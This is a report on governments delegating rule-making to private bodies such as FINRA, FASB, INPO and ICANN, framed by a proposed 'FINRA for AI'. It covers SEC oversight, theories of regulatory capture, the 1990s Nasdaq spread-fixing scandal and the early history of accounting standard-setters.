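# What States Learned from Delegating Rule-Making to Private Bodies, and What Applies to Frontier AI

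## What does it mean for a state to hand rule-making to a private body?

States often let private organizations write the rules that an industry must follow. In the United States, for example, a stockbroker may spend no more than $300 a year on business gifts to any one employee of a client firm. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private not-for-profit corporation that oversees more than 624,000 brokers, set this limit. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-05* (2026) announced the increase from $100, the limit since 1992, and listed exceptions, including wedding presents and tote bags with the firm's logo. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, approved the change in February 2026. Brokerage firms cannot opt out, because federal law requires them to belong to a body of this type.

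FINRA is a private rule-maker, a non-governmental body whose rules an industry must follow, either because the law requires it or because ignoring them is impractical. It is also a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which means that the industry supplies its members and funding, and that it writes and enforces rules for those members. The SEC is its supervising agency, the government body that approves, changes or reviews what it does. Other private rule-makers set accounting standards for listed companies, evaluate American nuclear power stations and coordinate the internet's system of names. In 2026 the chief executive of Google DeepMind proposed a "FINRA for AI", which gives the record of these older bodies practical relevance.

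### Where private authority comes from

The most helpful distinction for sorting these bodies comes from the political scientist Jessica Green. In *Rethinking Private Authority*, a study of global environmental rules, Green (2014) separated delegated from entrepreneurial authority. Delegated authority is rule-making power that a state gives to a private body and can take back. A private body builds entrepreneurial authority itself, by getting others to follow its rules without any grant from a state.

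Green's essay on the book, *Private Rules, Public Goods*, in The Regulatory Review, gives an example of each from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, states created a market in carbon offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions somewhere else. They delegated the checking of offset projects to private firms, which the treaty's secretariat could check in turn. By contrast, two non-governmental organizations (NGOs) wrote the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting standards for corporate emissions, while the large emitting countries were still arguing about emissions trading. Companies adopted it without any state requiring them to. Green argues that delegation tends to happen when powerful states agree and a strong institution exists to screen and monitor the private agents. Where states disagree, or the institution is weak or missing, private bodies are more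 likely to start making rules on their own.

Few bodies are purely one or the other. New York brokers made an agreement among themselves in 1792, and their exchange had detailed rules for more than a century before Congress required exchanges to register with the SEC in 1934. Dealers who traded outside the exchanges tried a voluntary body in 1936. According to the SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004), only 1,700 of about 6,000 dealers joined, and the SEC and leading investment bankers came to agree that such a body needed legal status. Congress provided it in 1938. ICANN, the internet names body, moved the opposite way. It began under contract to the US government and has run without that contract since 2016. This mixture affects how much control a state has, because withdrawing its grant removes only the authority that came from the grant.

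A regulator can also take a middle path, recognition, by treating a private body's standards as meeting a legal requirement. But a state can accept private standards without letting firms use them to comply with binding rules. *Blurred Lines* (Green, 2016) examined the 41 states whose climate policies included offsets, counting each member of the European Union separately. Many accepted private offset standards in voluntary programmes, but only Switzerland, the United States and Canada let firms use private rules in some capacity to comply with binding ones.

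### Why states delegate, and what they risk

Governments and private rule-makers most often cite expertise as the reason for delegating. According to the SEC, Congress thought securities trading was so intricate that the people writing and enforcing the rules should be close to it. The next reason is cost. Congress reasoned in 1938 that direct regulation would require a much larger SEC, more branch offices and a large increase in public spending, whereas a self-regulatory organization (SRO) charges the industry for its own supervision. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, argued in a speech that this funding also pays for closer supervision. In *Why do we need self-regulatory organizations?*, he said that FINRA or the SEC examines every member firm at least once every four years. He added that an SRO can hold firms to a higher standard than the law does. FINRA's rules require "just and equitable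 principles of trade", which covers unfair conduct that falls short of fraud.

Private bodies can also work across borders, beyond the reach of a national statute. A company that sells shares in several countries prefers to keep one set of accounts, and an internet address has to lead to the same place everywhere.

Speed is another common argument for delegation, though the gift rule doesn't support it well. FINRA was already collecting comments on its gift rules in August 2016, and the new limit took effect in March 2026. One slow rule proves little about the rest, but a private body whose rules need a government agency's approval must complete two sets of procedures.

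These reasons have rarely been tested against data. Cook was defending his own organization, and he conceded that it is much harder to assess objectively whether SROs deliver the benefits than to list them. Green's study of carbon offsets is one of the few tests. If governments adopted private standards because they lacked expertise, then richer states, which presumably have more capacity, should have adopted them less often, and adopters should have relied on them for binding rules. Green found instead that the best predictor of adoption was the number of NGOs active in a country. Private rule-makers and their allies pushed their standards, and governments took them up. The study mostly covers voluntary carbon programmes, so its findings may not hold for securities or nuclear safety. They are still a reason to check in each case whether the government lacked the expertise.

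Economists describe the main risk of delegation as a principal-agent problem. A client (the principal) hires a lawyer (the agent) because the lawyer knows more, but for the same reason the client cannot easily tell whether the lawyer did good work or padded the bill. The client can pay for closer monitoring or put up with some slack. When a state delegates rule-making, the state is the client and the private body is the lawyer. Unlike most lawyers, however, the private body draws an income from the other side, the industry it regulates. The SEC's 2004 release calls this conflict of interest "inherent" in self-regulation. It also cites the SEC's large 1961–63 study of the securities markets, which concluded that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) naturally tend to protect their members and falter without vigilant oversight.

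More monitoring alone does not fix this. In *Competence versus control*, Abbott and colleagues (2020) argued that a problem of power underlies the problem of information in indirect government. A competent agent has leverage because the state depends on its abilities. Tight control reduces that leverage, but also some of the competence. FINRA and its predecessor have drawn complaints about both industry power and lost expertise. According to Cook, the SEC found more than once that the industry had too much influence over the predecessor, while several commentators have more recently objected that member firms have too little say and that FINRA therefore fails to use the expertise that justified self-regulation.

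A state can limit the risk of delegating by keeping the power to write the rule itself, enforce it, or withdraw the delegation if the private body fails.

### What counts as capture

The outcome states fear most is capture, a term people use loosely. Its best-known source is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in their chapter on the article, pointed out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it. Stigler argued that as a rule an industry acquires its regulation, and that the regulation operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Politicians supply rules, and firms pay for them with campaign money and other support. Firms usually prefer barriers against new competitors to cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which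 had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Consumers bear the cost, but each loses too little to make studying the matter worthwhile.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, so he expected stricter limits in states where rail hauls were short and the railroads had more to lose. He fitted the equation

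W = a + bF + cH + dR

where W is a state's weight limit, F the number of trucks per 1,000 farm workers, H the average length of a railroad freight haul and R the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. All three coefficients came out positive, as he had predicted. For four-wheel trucks, each extra mile of average haul went with a limit about 29 pounds higher, and the three variables together accounted for half of the variation among 48 states.

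But other explanations fit the same data. Carrigan and Coglianese relayed an objection from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that states with long rail hauls may just be thinly populated, so a heavy truck endangers fewer people there. A legislature that cared only about safety might have set similar limits.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, built a stricter definition out of objections like this one. They began from a point by the economist Roger Noll, that every regulation moves income from someone to someone else, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. On their definition, capture is the consistent or repeated steering of regulation, in law or in its application, away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. A person who alleges it should do the following:

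- state what the public interest is, definitely enough that someone else could show the statement to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Stigler's truck data fail on the last item, and a letter that later writers often cite fails on the second. In the letter, written in 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the new federal railroad commission, because it would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. The letter shows what railroads might hope for, but Carpenter and Moss noted that it contains only a prediction and no direct evidence of what the commission later did.

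They also treated capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. The distinction matters because many people who allege capture go straight to recommending deregulation, which a finding of weak capture does not support.

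Carpenter and Moss acknowledged that the strict test will miss some real capture, because intent is hard to prove. It is probably harder to prove for private rule-makers than for government agencies, since private bodies often have no duty to publish their deliberations. Industry influence is also part of their design. Member firms get seats on a board or a drafting committee because they bring expertise, so those seats alone cannot count as capture. Even the first item on the list, defining the public interest, is harder for private bodies. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested measuring the public interest by the purpose of the statute that created a regulation. That works reasonably well for FINRA, but a body that built its own authority may have no such statute, and its charter or the harm it promised to prevent has to serve as the measure instead.

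### Five questions for every case

Much about a private rule-maker depends on who writes its rules, who must approve them, who pays for its work, who enforces the rules and hears appeals, and who can take its power back. Industry gains influence by writing the rules or funding the body. The state's control depends on its power to approve rules and to withdraw the body's authority. Enforcement has to be considered separately because a strict rule can be laxly enforced, and appeals matter to small firms that suspect larger competitors of writing the rules against them.

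The table gives short answers for four cases: FINRA; the US Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and its international counterpart, the IASB; the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO); and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN).

| Body | Who writes the rule? | Who must approve it? | Who pays? | Who enforces it and hears appeals? | Who can take the power back? |
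|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its staff and board, with industry and public members | The SEC, with few exceptions | Member firms | FINRA; appeals go to the SEC, then federal courts | The SEC or Congress |
| FASB and IASB | The boards themselves | The SEC recognizes FASB as standard-setter; adopting countries decide on IASB standards | FASB: mainly fees on listed companies; IASB: contributions and sales | Auditors, securities regulators and courts | The SEC or Congress; each adopting country |
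| INPO | Its staff, with the operators' experts | No government agency | Member utilities | INPO, through evaluations and peer pressure; no public appeal | No state gave it; the public nuclear regulator can step in |
| ICANN | Groups of internet businesses, users and others | ICANN's own board; governments only advise | Fees from the domain-name business | ICANN, by contract; independent panels review its decisions | No government; its own community can remove the board |

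The bodies differ most in the last column. The SEC can amend FINRA's rules, remove its officers or revoke its registration. At the other extreme, no government can take back ICANN's authority in that way.

### What four cases can prove

Green wrote of private authority in general that "We know a lot about a few cases", and the warning applies here. Even if each of the five questions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and four cases could cover at most four of them. If the best-behaved body has, say, the strongest supervising agency, it will also differ from the others in its industry, age and funding, and we cannot tell from a comparison alone which difference explains its behavior.

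The four bodies also all survived. The voluntary dealers' body of 1936 lasted about two years in that form and few people remember it, but leaving out such failures would make delegation look better than it is. Green dealt with this problem by drawing a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002. She found that states delegated to private actors persistently but to a limited extent, and kept them under careful control. No comparable sample exists for the domestic regulation of dangerous or complex industries.

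Survival is also a poor measure of success. In its 2004 release, the SEC observed that nobody had radically revised or dismantled the SRO system since its establishment, and reported a general view that it had served government, industry and investors well. But a body can last because it protects the public, because it suits the firms it regulates, as Stigler would have expected, or because laws are hard to change. The four cases are also largely American, with the London-based IASB as the exception. Cook remarked that the United States is one of the few countries where SROs have long been integral to securities regulation, so some of what looks like good design may depend on American courts, agencies and habits of litigation.

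Close study of a few cases is better suited to testing general claims and looking for causes. A single counterexample can disprove a general claim. For example, if nuclear operators obeyed a body that no law made them join, then legal compulsion is not always necessary. Researchers can also trace events within one case to see whether a body's conduct changed after a scandal, a new statute or a change in its board, while the industry and the country stayed the same. Such evidence comes closer to showing cause than any comparison across the rows of the table.

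## How do FINRA and other securities self-regulators make rules, and who checks them?

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges in charge of their own members and gave the new SEC weak powers over the exchanges. An exchange had to register and file its rules, but it could change most of them without permission. If the SEC wanted a different rule on one of about a dozen subjects, such as trading hours or commission rates, it had to ask the exchange first. It could order the change only after a refusal and a hearing. The SEC could not review an exchange's disciplinary decisions. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered member firms, without giving a reason, to cut their private wires to a Dallas dealer, and the Supreme Court noted that the SEC had no jurisdiction to review such an order.

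According to the U.S. Code, Congress added the Maloney Act to the Exchange Act as section 15A on June 25, 1938. The Act extended self-regulation to dealers who traded outside the exchanges. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, registered the next year. The SEC had more control over the NASD than over the exchanges, because it could block the association's rule changes and hear appeals against its discipline. Dealers did not have to join, but members could deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that sold new share issues could hardly stay out. Congress did not generally require membership until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). From the mid-1960s until 1983, the SEC supervised the non-members itself.

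### What moved to the SEC in 1975

Congress took away much of the exchanges' freedom in 1975, after they had used it badly. The brokers who signed the 1792 agreement had promised one another not to undercut a minimum commission, and the New York Stock Exchange still fixed minimum rates in the early 1970s. Pension funds therefore paid far more than it cost to handle their large orders. The exchange had also neglected its members' finances, letting some firms operate with too little capital. Those firms were among the many that collapsed after a surge in trading overwhelmed brokers' back offices in the late 1960s. The SEC ended fixed commissions on May 1, 1975, and Congress rewrote section 19 of the Exchange Act a month later.

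| SEC's power | Over exchanges before 1975 | Over the NASD before 1975 | Over both since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stop a rule change | Only afterwards, on listed subjects | Could disapprove it within 30 days | Most changes need approval first |
| To write a rule itself | On listed subjects, after a request and a hearing | On a few subjects, after a request and a hearing | On any subject within the Act's purposes |
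| To review discipline | None | On appeal or on its own initiative | On appeal or on its own initiative |

Congress wanted the SEC to have the same powers over every SRO and to be better able to make SROs carry out their duties, according to the note on section 19 reprinted by CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. Before 1975, the SEC's main threat against an exchange was to suspend or withdraw its registration, which was hard to believe because it would have closed the market. The 1975 amendments added milder sanctions, including censure and limits on an SRO's activities. They also created the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, which writes rules for dealers in local government bonds but leaves enforcement to others.

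FINRA was formed in July 2007, when the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms. Firms that belonged to both had been following two rulebooks. The exchange had become a for-profit company in 2006, the same year the NASD finished selling its own market, Nasdaq. Exchanges are still self-regulators, but many now pay FINRA to do the regulatory work. FINRA watches for manipulation across 35 stock and options exchanges, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

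### One rule, from the board to the market

Section 19, titled *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* in the U.S. Code, governs the process for rule changes. A recent change to FINRA's Rule 4210 went through nearly every step in that process.

The rule covers margin accounts, in which customers trade partly with money they borrow from their broker. Under the old version, a customer who bought and sold the same security on the same day four or more times in five business days was a "pattern day trader" and generally had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. FINRA asked for comments on the rule in 2024, and in September 2025 its board approved a replacement. The new version drops the $25,000 minimum and requires every customer's account to hold enough equity for the positions open at each point in the day. Brokers can block risky trades as they happen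 or calculate any shortfall once, after trading ends.

The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026) records that FINRA filed the proposal on December 29, 2025. The SEC published it on January 14 and took comments until February 4. The SEC has 45 days from publication to approve a rule, disapprove it or open formal proceedings, and it can extend this to 90. It extended the deadline here and approved the rule on April 14, the ninetieth day. The rule took effect on June 4, as FINRA announced, almost nine months after the board's vote.

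Most comments were favorable. Individual investors called the $25,000 minimum a barrier that favored the wealthy, and brokers such as Charles Schwab and Robinhood also wanted it removed. The main objection came from the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state regulators. It argued that commission-free apps and social media promoters were drawing inexperienced people into speculation, so the original dangers remained. It also thought the choice between methods gave brokers too much discretion, and it asked FINRA for more empirical evidence. FINRA replied that the new rule replaces an outdated margin requirement without abolishing margin, and that firms already monitor risk in real time. The SEC agreed and added that the new rule covers some risky trades that the old one missed, such as options bought on the day they expire.

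Between filing and approval, FINRA made only one substantive change to the rule, extending the time to adapt from 12 months to 18 as two trade associations had asked. It changed nothing in response to NASAA's objections. This indicates that the main drafting happens before filing, though it isn't good evidence of capture, because ordinary investors also wanted the rule. FINRA's staff, committees and board have usually settled a proposal by the time the public sees it in the Federal Register. NASAA complained that FINRA had not put the text out for public comment before filing it, and the SEC answered that FINRA had no duty to.

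The legal test is also fairly easy for FINRA to meet. The SEC must approve a rule that it finds consistent with the Exchange Act, even if a better rule is available. The Act requires, among other things, that rules protect investors and the public interest. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. Some filings, including most fee changes, take effect immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them.

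SEC approval is still not automatic. In January 2026 FINRA filed changes to its rules on underwriting terms and private placements, which are sales of securities outside the public markets. In April the SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to approve them, which can extend the review to 240 days from the proposal's publication.

### How the SEC can overrule FINRA

Under section 19(c), the SEC can add to, delete from or repeal an SRO's rules without waiting for a filing, as long as it first gives notice and takes comments. This is a strong form of the public backstop, the state's standing power to step in.

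The SEC can also review disciplinary penalties. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to FINRA's own National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. Those punished by other securities self-regulators have the same right. In August 2026 the SEC reviewed a fine and a ban that the country's largest clearing agency, a body that settles trades, had imposed on a defunct broker. The SEC cancelled the fine and upheld the ban, Law360's *SEC Scraps Broker's Fine But Backs Trade-Clearing Ban* reported. After a constitutional challenge by the firm Alpine Securities, FINRA also began delaying expulsions until the SEC has reviewed them.

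These appeals protect brokers much better than they protect customers. On appeal, the SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty but cannot increase it, and a customer who thinks FINRA was too lenient with a broker cannot appeal. The law checks leniency through section 19(g), which requires an SRO to enforce its own rules and the securities laws. If an SRO fails to do so without reasonable justification, section 19(h) allows the SEC to censure it, restrict its activities, remove its officers or directors, or suspend or revoke its registration. But the SEC must first notice that enforcement is missing, which is much harder than reviewing a penalty that someone has appealed.

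### Who sits on the board, and who pays

FINRA's board has between 22 and 25 members, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). One seat belongs to the chief executive, ten to the industry, and the rest to public governors, who outnumber the industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the ten industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-size and large firms. The board itself, rather than investors or the government, appoints the public governors from a list drawn up by its nominating committee, according to FINRA's announcement of four new governors.

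About 3,200 member firms pay for most of FINRA's work. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1,623 million. Of this, $1,089 million comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's income, trading volume and number of brokers. Another $420 million comes from charges for services such as registration and exams, and $114 million from contract work, mainly for exchanges. Projected operating expenses are $1,224 million, about 10 percent less than in the 2025 budget, partly because FINRA paid staff to leave voluntarily. FINRA also has reserves, originally from the sale of Nasdaq, and its board wants them to cover at least a year of spending.

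FINRA says it budgets as if it will collect no fines, and that its board or the board's finance committee must approve each use of the money it does collect. This is its response to firms that sometimes complain that a regulator with the power to fine will use it to raise money. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, less than 5 percent of its operating revenue. It can spend this money only on certain purposes, such as investor education, new technology and topping up low reserves.

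The fee on trading creates a less obvious conflict of interest. FINRA earns more when its members' customers trade more, and it expected the new day-trading rule to bring more small investors into the market. The incentive is probably weak, because FINRA has been collecting more than it needs. It returned $50 million of its 2024 fees to member firms in 2025 and $100 million of its 2025 fees in March 2026.

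### The Nasdaq pricing scandal

The clearest case of capture in this system occurred in the 1990s, when the NASD both owned and policed Nasdaq. Trading on Nasdaq went through dealers called market makers. Each offered to buy a stock at one price and sell it at a higher one, and earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Many dealers competed for orders in the popular stocks, so spreads of a single eighth should have been common.

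*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (William Christie and Paul Schultz, 1994) compared 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks with 100 stocks of similar price and size on the New York and American exchanges. If dealers had no preference among fractions, about half of all quotes should fall on odd eighths (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8). Quotes for the exchange-listed stocks were spread across the full range of eighths, but odd eighths were almost entirely missing from quotes for 70 of the Nasdaq stocks, including Apple.

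A dealer who quotes only in even eighths of a dollar can change a price only in steps of 25 cents, so the spread is at least 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 if the spread had been one eighth. Christie and Schultz found that trading volume and other ordinary influences on spreads could not account for the gap, and asked whether the dealers were tacitly colluding.

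Newspapers reported the findings on May 26 and 27, 1994. A follow-up paper by Christie, Harris and Schultz, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began to use odd eighths on May 27, and average spreads in these stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Intel and Apple followed on the next trading day. The economists had individual dealers' quotes for only Apple and Microsoft, and nearly all the dealers in each of those stocks switched together.

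Grossman, Miller and colleagues (1997) defended the dealers in *Clustering and Competition in Asset Markets*, arguing that prices gather on round fractions in many competitive markets, so missing fractions do not prove collusion. That is a fair objection to the original data, but it explains the events of May 27 less well, since the cost of dealing in Microsoft had presumably not halved overnight.

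The Justice Department also investigated, and in July 1996 it sued 24 market makers and proposed a settlement at the same time. Its complaint, available on the government's govinfo site, alleged that the quoting convention was an agreement to fix prices in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Under the convention, a dealer whose spread was three quarters of a dollar or more quoted only in even eighths of a dollar. The settlement barred the firms from following the convention and from harassing dealers who offered better prices. Investors also brought a class action, which the firms settled for about $1 billion.

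The SEC investigated the NASD as well as the dealers. Over more than eighteen months, its staff reviewed thousands of hours of taped conversations and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents, according to the appendix to its August 1996 report. The SEC concluded that the convention did not result from natural economic forces. It found that the NASD had become aware of the convention through events in 1990 and 1992, before Christie and Schultz had published anything, but had not investigated it properly. The NASD had also been lax in enforcing two basic rules that required market makers to trade at the prices they posted and to report their trades on time.

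The NASD was far stricter with some of the market makers' customers. Nasdaq had a system that automatically filled small orders at market makers' posted prices. Day traders used it to trade against those who were slow to update their quotes, which the market makers hated. The SEC found that market makers had undue influence over the NASD's disciplinary process and that the NASD had put special emphasis on cases against these traders.

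This episode meets Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture much better than Stigler's truck data did. Section 19(g) of the statute defined the public interest by requiring the NASD to enforce its rules. Enforcement moved away from that duty and towards the dealers' interests, and the SEC identified the committees through which the dealers had influenced it. However, the NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC had its own reputation to protect. It had held all the powers of the 1975 amendments for nearly twenty years, but two academics exposed the convention by examining price data.

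The settlement contained 14 undertakings. The NASD agreed to give independent public and non-industry members at least half the seats on its board, keep an independent internal audit, use professional hearing officers in disciplinary cases and spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance. It had already begun to separate its regulatory arm from the market. The SEC also adopted the Order Handling Rules, and in January 1997 it approved the NASD rules that put them into practice on Nasdaq. Dealers now had to display a customer's order if it offered a better price than their own quote, so customers could narrow the spread themselves. *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* (Barclay, Christie and colleagues, 1999) found that spreads fell sharply as the rules came in, without harm to market quality. The reform probably worked so quickly in part because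 it did not depend on the NASD's willingness to discipline its members.

### Enforcement since the scandal

FINRA's worst failures since then involved two frauds. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua, partly through a brokerage that was a member of the NASD and then of FINRA. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. FINRA's board asked a committee under Charles Bowsher, a former head of the federal audit office, to investigate. The committee reported in 2009 that the NASD had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The NASD had not pursued them properly, partly because staff doubted whether the certificates counted as securities. The committee also thought that examiners had come across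 facts in the Madoff case that deserved more inquiry.

FINRA defended itself in the Madoff case by saying that the fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which it had no authority to examine. The SEC had that authority and also failed to catch the fraud. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992, and that its Fort Worth office had suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme since 1997. The two cases are poor evidence that a private regulator is worse than a public one, but they show that having both does not guarantee that fraud will be caught. FINRA later set up a central fraud detection office.

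Research on ordinary misconduct reveals more about FINRA's daily work. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses FINRA's public database, BrokerCheck, to follow every registered adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15 percent. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those who did were working in the industry again within a year.

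This record includes customer complaints that firms settled, and a firm may settle a weak claim to save on legal fees. But it is hard to see why weak claims would predict later offenses so well. In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?*, FINRA's own economists, Qureshi and Sokobin (2015), similarly found that the fifth of brokers their model rated riskiest accounted for more than half of the later cases of harm to investors. So FINRA had the information to find likely repeat offenders. In 2021 it adopted a rule that lets it require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside or accept other restrictions.

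BrokerCheck is only useful if the records stay in it, but brokers can ask an arbitrator to recommend deleting ("expunging") a complaint. The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose lawyers represent investors against brokers, reported in 2013 that arbitrators had granted about nine in ten such requests in settled cases. Customers who have settled have little reason to object. *Deleting Misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, so arbitrators were deleting useful warnings. FINRA tightened the process in 2023. Requests that follow a settlement now go to three specially trained arbitrators, who must all agree, and state regulators receive notice and can take part. These changes directly address the criticism, but the published studies all cover the years before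 them.

FINRA's disciplinary actions continued to fall in 2025, to 431 from 552 in 2024, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). That year FINRA barred 187 people, suspended 235, expelled one firm and ordered $17.1 million in restitution. FINRA says it is resolving more problems informally before they grow. Its accounts show that income from fines and related items rose from $65.4 million in 2024 to $77.6 million in 2025. Case counts alone don't show whether brokers are behaving better or FINRA is looking less hard.

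### The rule review and the calls for abolition

In 2025 FINRA began FINRA Forward, a broad review of its rules to remove what it calls unnecessary burdens. By the end of the year it had made more than 30 updates to rules and guidance. It also commissioned an outside review of its enforcement process and appeared open to the recommendations, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*. Lawyers expected firms to get more transparency, more chances to defend themselves early, and easier credit for cooperating.

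Investors' lawyers are less satisfied. Their association, PIABA (2026), objected in a comment letter that proposed changes to arbitration would let FINRA allow more dismissals before a hearing and shrink the pool of arbitrators. PIABA's members earn their living from these cases, so they have a financial stake in the rules, but they are also among the few organized groups that regularly argue for customers.

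The most consequential proposal would let industry governors outnumber public ones on FINRA's board. FINRA asked the SEC for this change on November 2, 2026, as Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported. The board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more seats for the industry than for the public, and governors could serve nine consecutive years instead of six. The industry could also hold majorities on the nominations and regulatory policy committees, but the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA has to apply separately for release from the 1996 undertaking on board membership.

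FINRA argues that the reason for the safeguard disappeared when the NASD sold Nasdaq, and that a larger industry share would bring in more expertise. It also says that professional staff now control enforcement decisions and that the SEC supervises everything. The sale removed one conflict, since FINRA no longer profits from a market it polices, but it left the one the SEC described in 1996, in which regulated firms influenced their own discipline. FINRA's strongest argument is that its staff and hearing officers are independent, but the board chooses the chief executive and approves the budget, so their independence depends partly on who controls the board.

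The Exchange Act does little to protect the public majority on FINRA's board. It requires only that FINRA's rules give members fair representation and that at least one director represent investors and the companies that issue securities. FINRA's bylaws require the public majority, while the settlement guarantees public members only half the seats. The SEC can agree to change both the bylaws and the settlement.

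Others want to abolish FINRA. *Mandate for Leadership* (2023), the Heritage Foundation's policy program for a conservative president, proposed moving FINRA's functions into the SEC. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published an article that made a similar case against all SROs and called them an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The critics mainly object that FINRA has the powers of a government agency without the same duties of openness and accountability. FINRA replies that it answers to Congress and the SEC, publishes its finances, submits its fees for public comment, and costs taxpayers nothing.

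The taxpayer argument for keeping FINRA is weaker than it sounds, because fees on securities trades already offset the SEC's appropriation and Congress could fund a larger SEC the same way. A better argument is that the SEC would have to absorb a very large organization without losing the people who know the firms. FINRA's operating expenses are more than half the SEC's whole budget of roughly $2.1 billion. The SEC also once directly supervised the dealers who stayed out of the NASD, and Congress ended that arrangement in 1983 with the SEC's support.

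The SEC can also take back a single task. In November 2026 it proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US stocks and options that the SROs jointly govern and a FINRA subsidiary operates. The plan would cut costs and replace the SROs' shared governance with federal oversight, according to Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*.

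## Why do private boards write accounting standards, and who can overrule them?

An accounting standard is a rule for turning what happens in a business into the numbers in its published accounts. One such rule can change those numbers a great deal, as stock options show. An option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted. Suppose a company whose shares trade at $50 gives its staff one million options to buy at $50. If the share price typically swings by 30 percent a year, the interest rate is 5 percent, the shares pay no dividend and staff wait six years to buy, each option is worth about $20 under the Black-Scholes formula, a common method for pricing options. Under the American rule of 1972, the company subtracted the purchase price from the share price on the day of the grant, got zero and recorded no expense. The rule that replaced it in 2004 requires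 the company to record about $20 million of pay, spread over the years in which staff earn the options.

The SEC could write accounting standards itself, because the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 gave it the power to prescribe how companies with publicly traded securities prepare their accounts. It has nearly always left this to private boards. It supervises the present one, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), more loosely than it supervises FINRA, and FASB does not need its approval for each new standard.

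### The two boards before FASB

In April 1938, in Accounting Series Release No. 4, the SEC said it would presume accounts misleading if they followed principles without "substantial authoritative support", even if the company explained itself in a footnote. The accountants' professional body, now the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set out to supply that support. Its Committee on Accounting Procedure issued 51 bulletins over two decades. But the committee's members were part-time, and it often accepted several treatments of the same transaction, so companies could pick the most flattering one.

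The AICPA replaced the committee in 1959 with the Accounting Principles Board, whose members kept their jobs at audit firms, companies and universities. A dispute over a tax credit showed how weak the new board was. From 1962, companies that bought equipment could deduct up to 7 percent of the price from their taxes. The board ruled that they should spread the benefit over the life of the equipment, so that a $70,000 credit on a machine lasting ten years would add $7,000 a year to profit. Many companies wanted to count the whole credit at once, and several of the largest audit firms refused to follow the ruling. The SEC announced in January 1963 that it would accept either method, and the board gave in the next year. When the board tried again in 1971 to make companies spread the credit, Congress passed a law that let every company choose.

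A committee under Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, then recommended a board of full-time members who would leave their employers. FASB began work in 1973 with seven such members. A separate body, the Financial Accounting Foundation, appointed them and raised the board's money. That December, the SEC declared FASB's standards authoritative unless the SEC itself decided otherwise. According to its 2003 policy statement, the SEC had concluded that investors would benefit from the private sector's expertise and resources.

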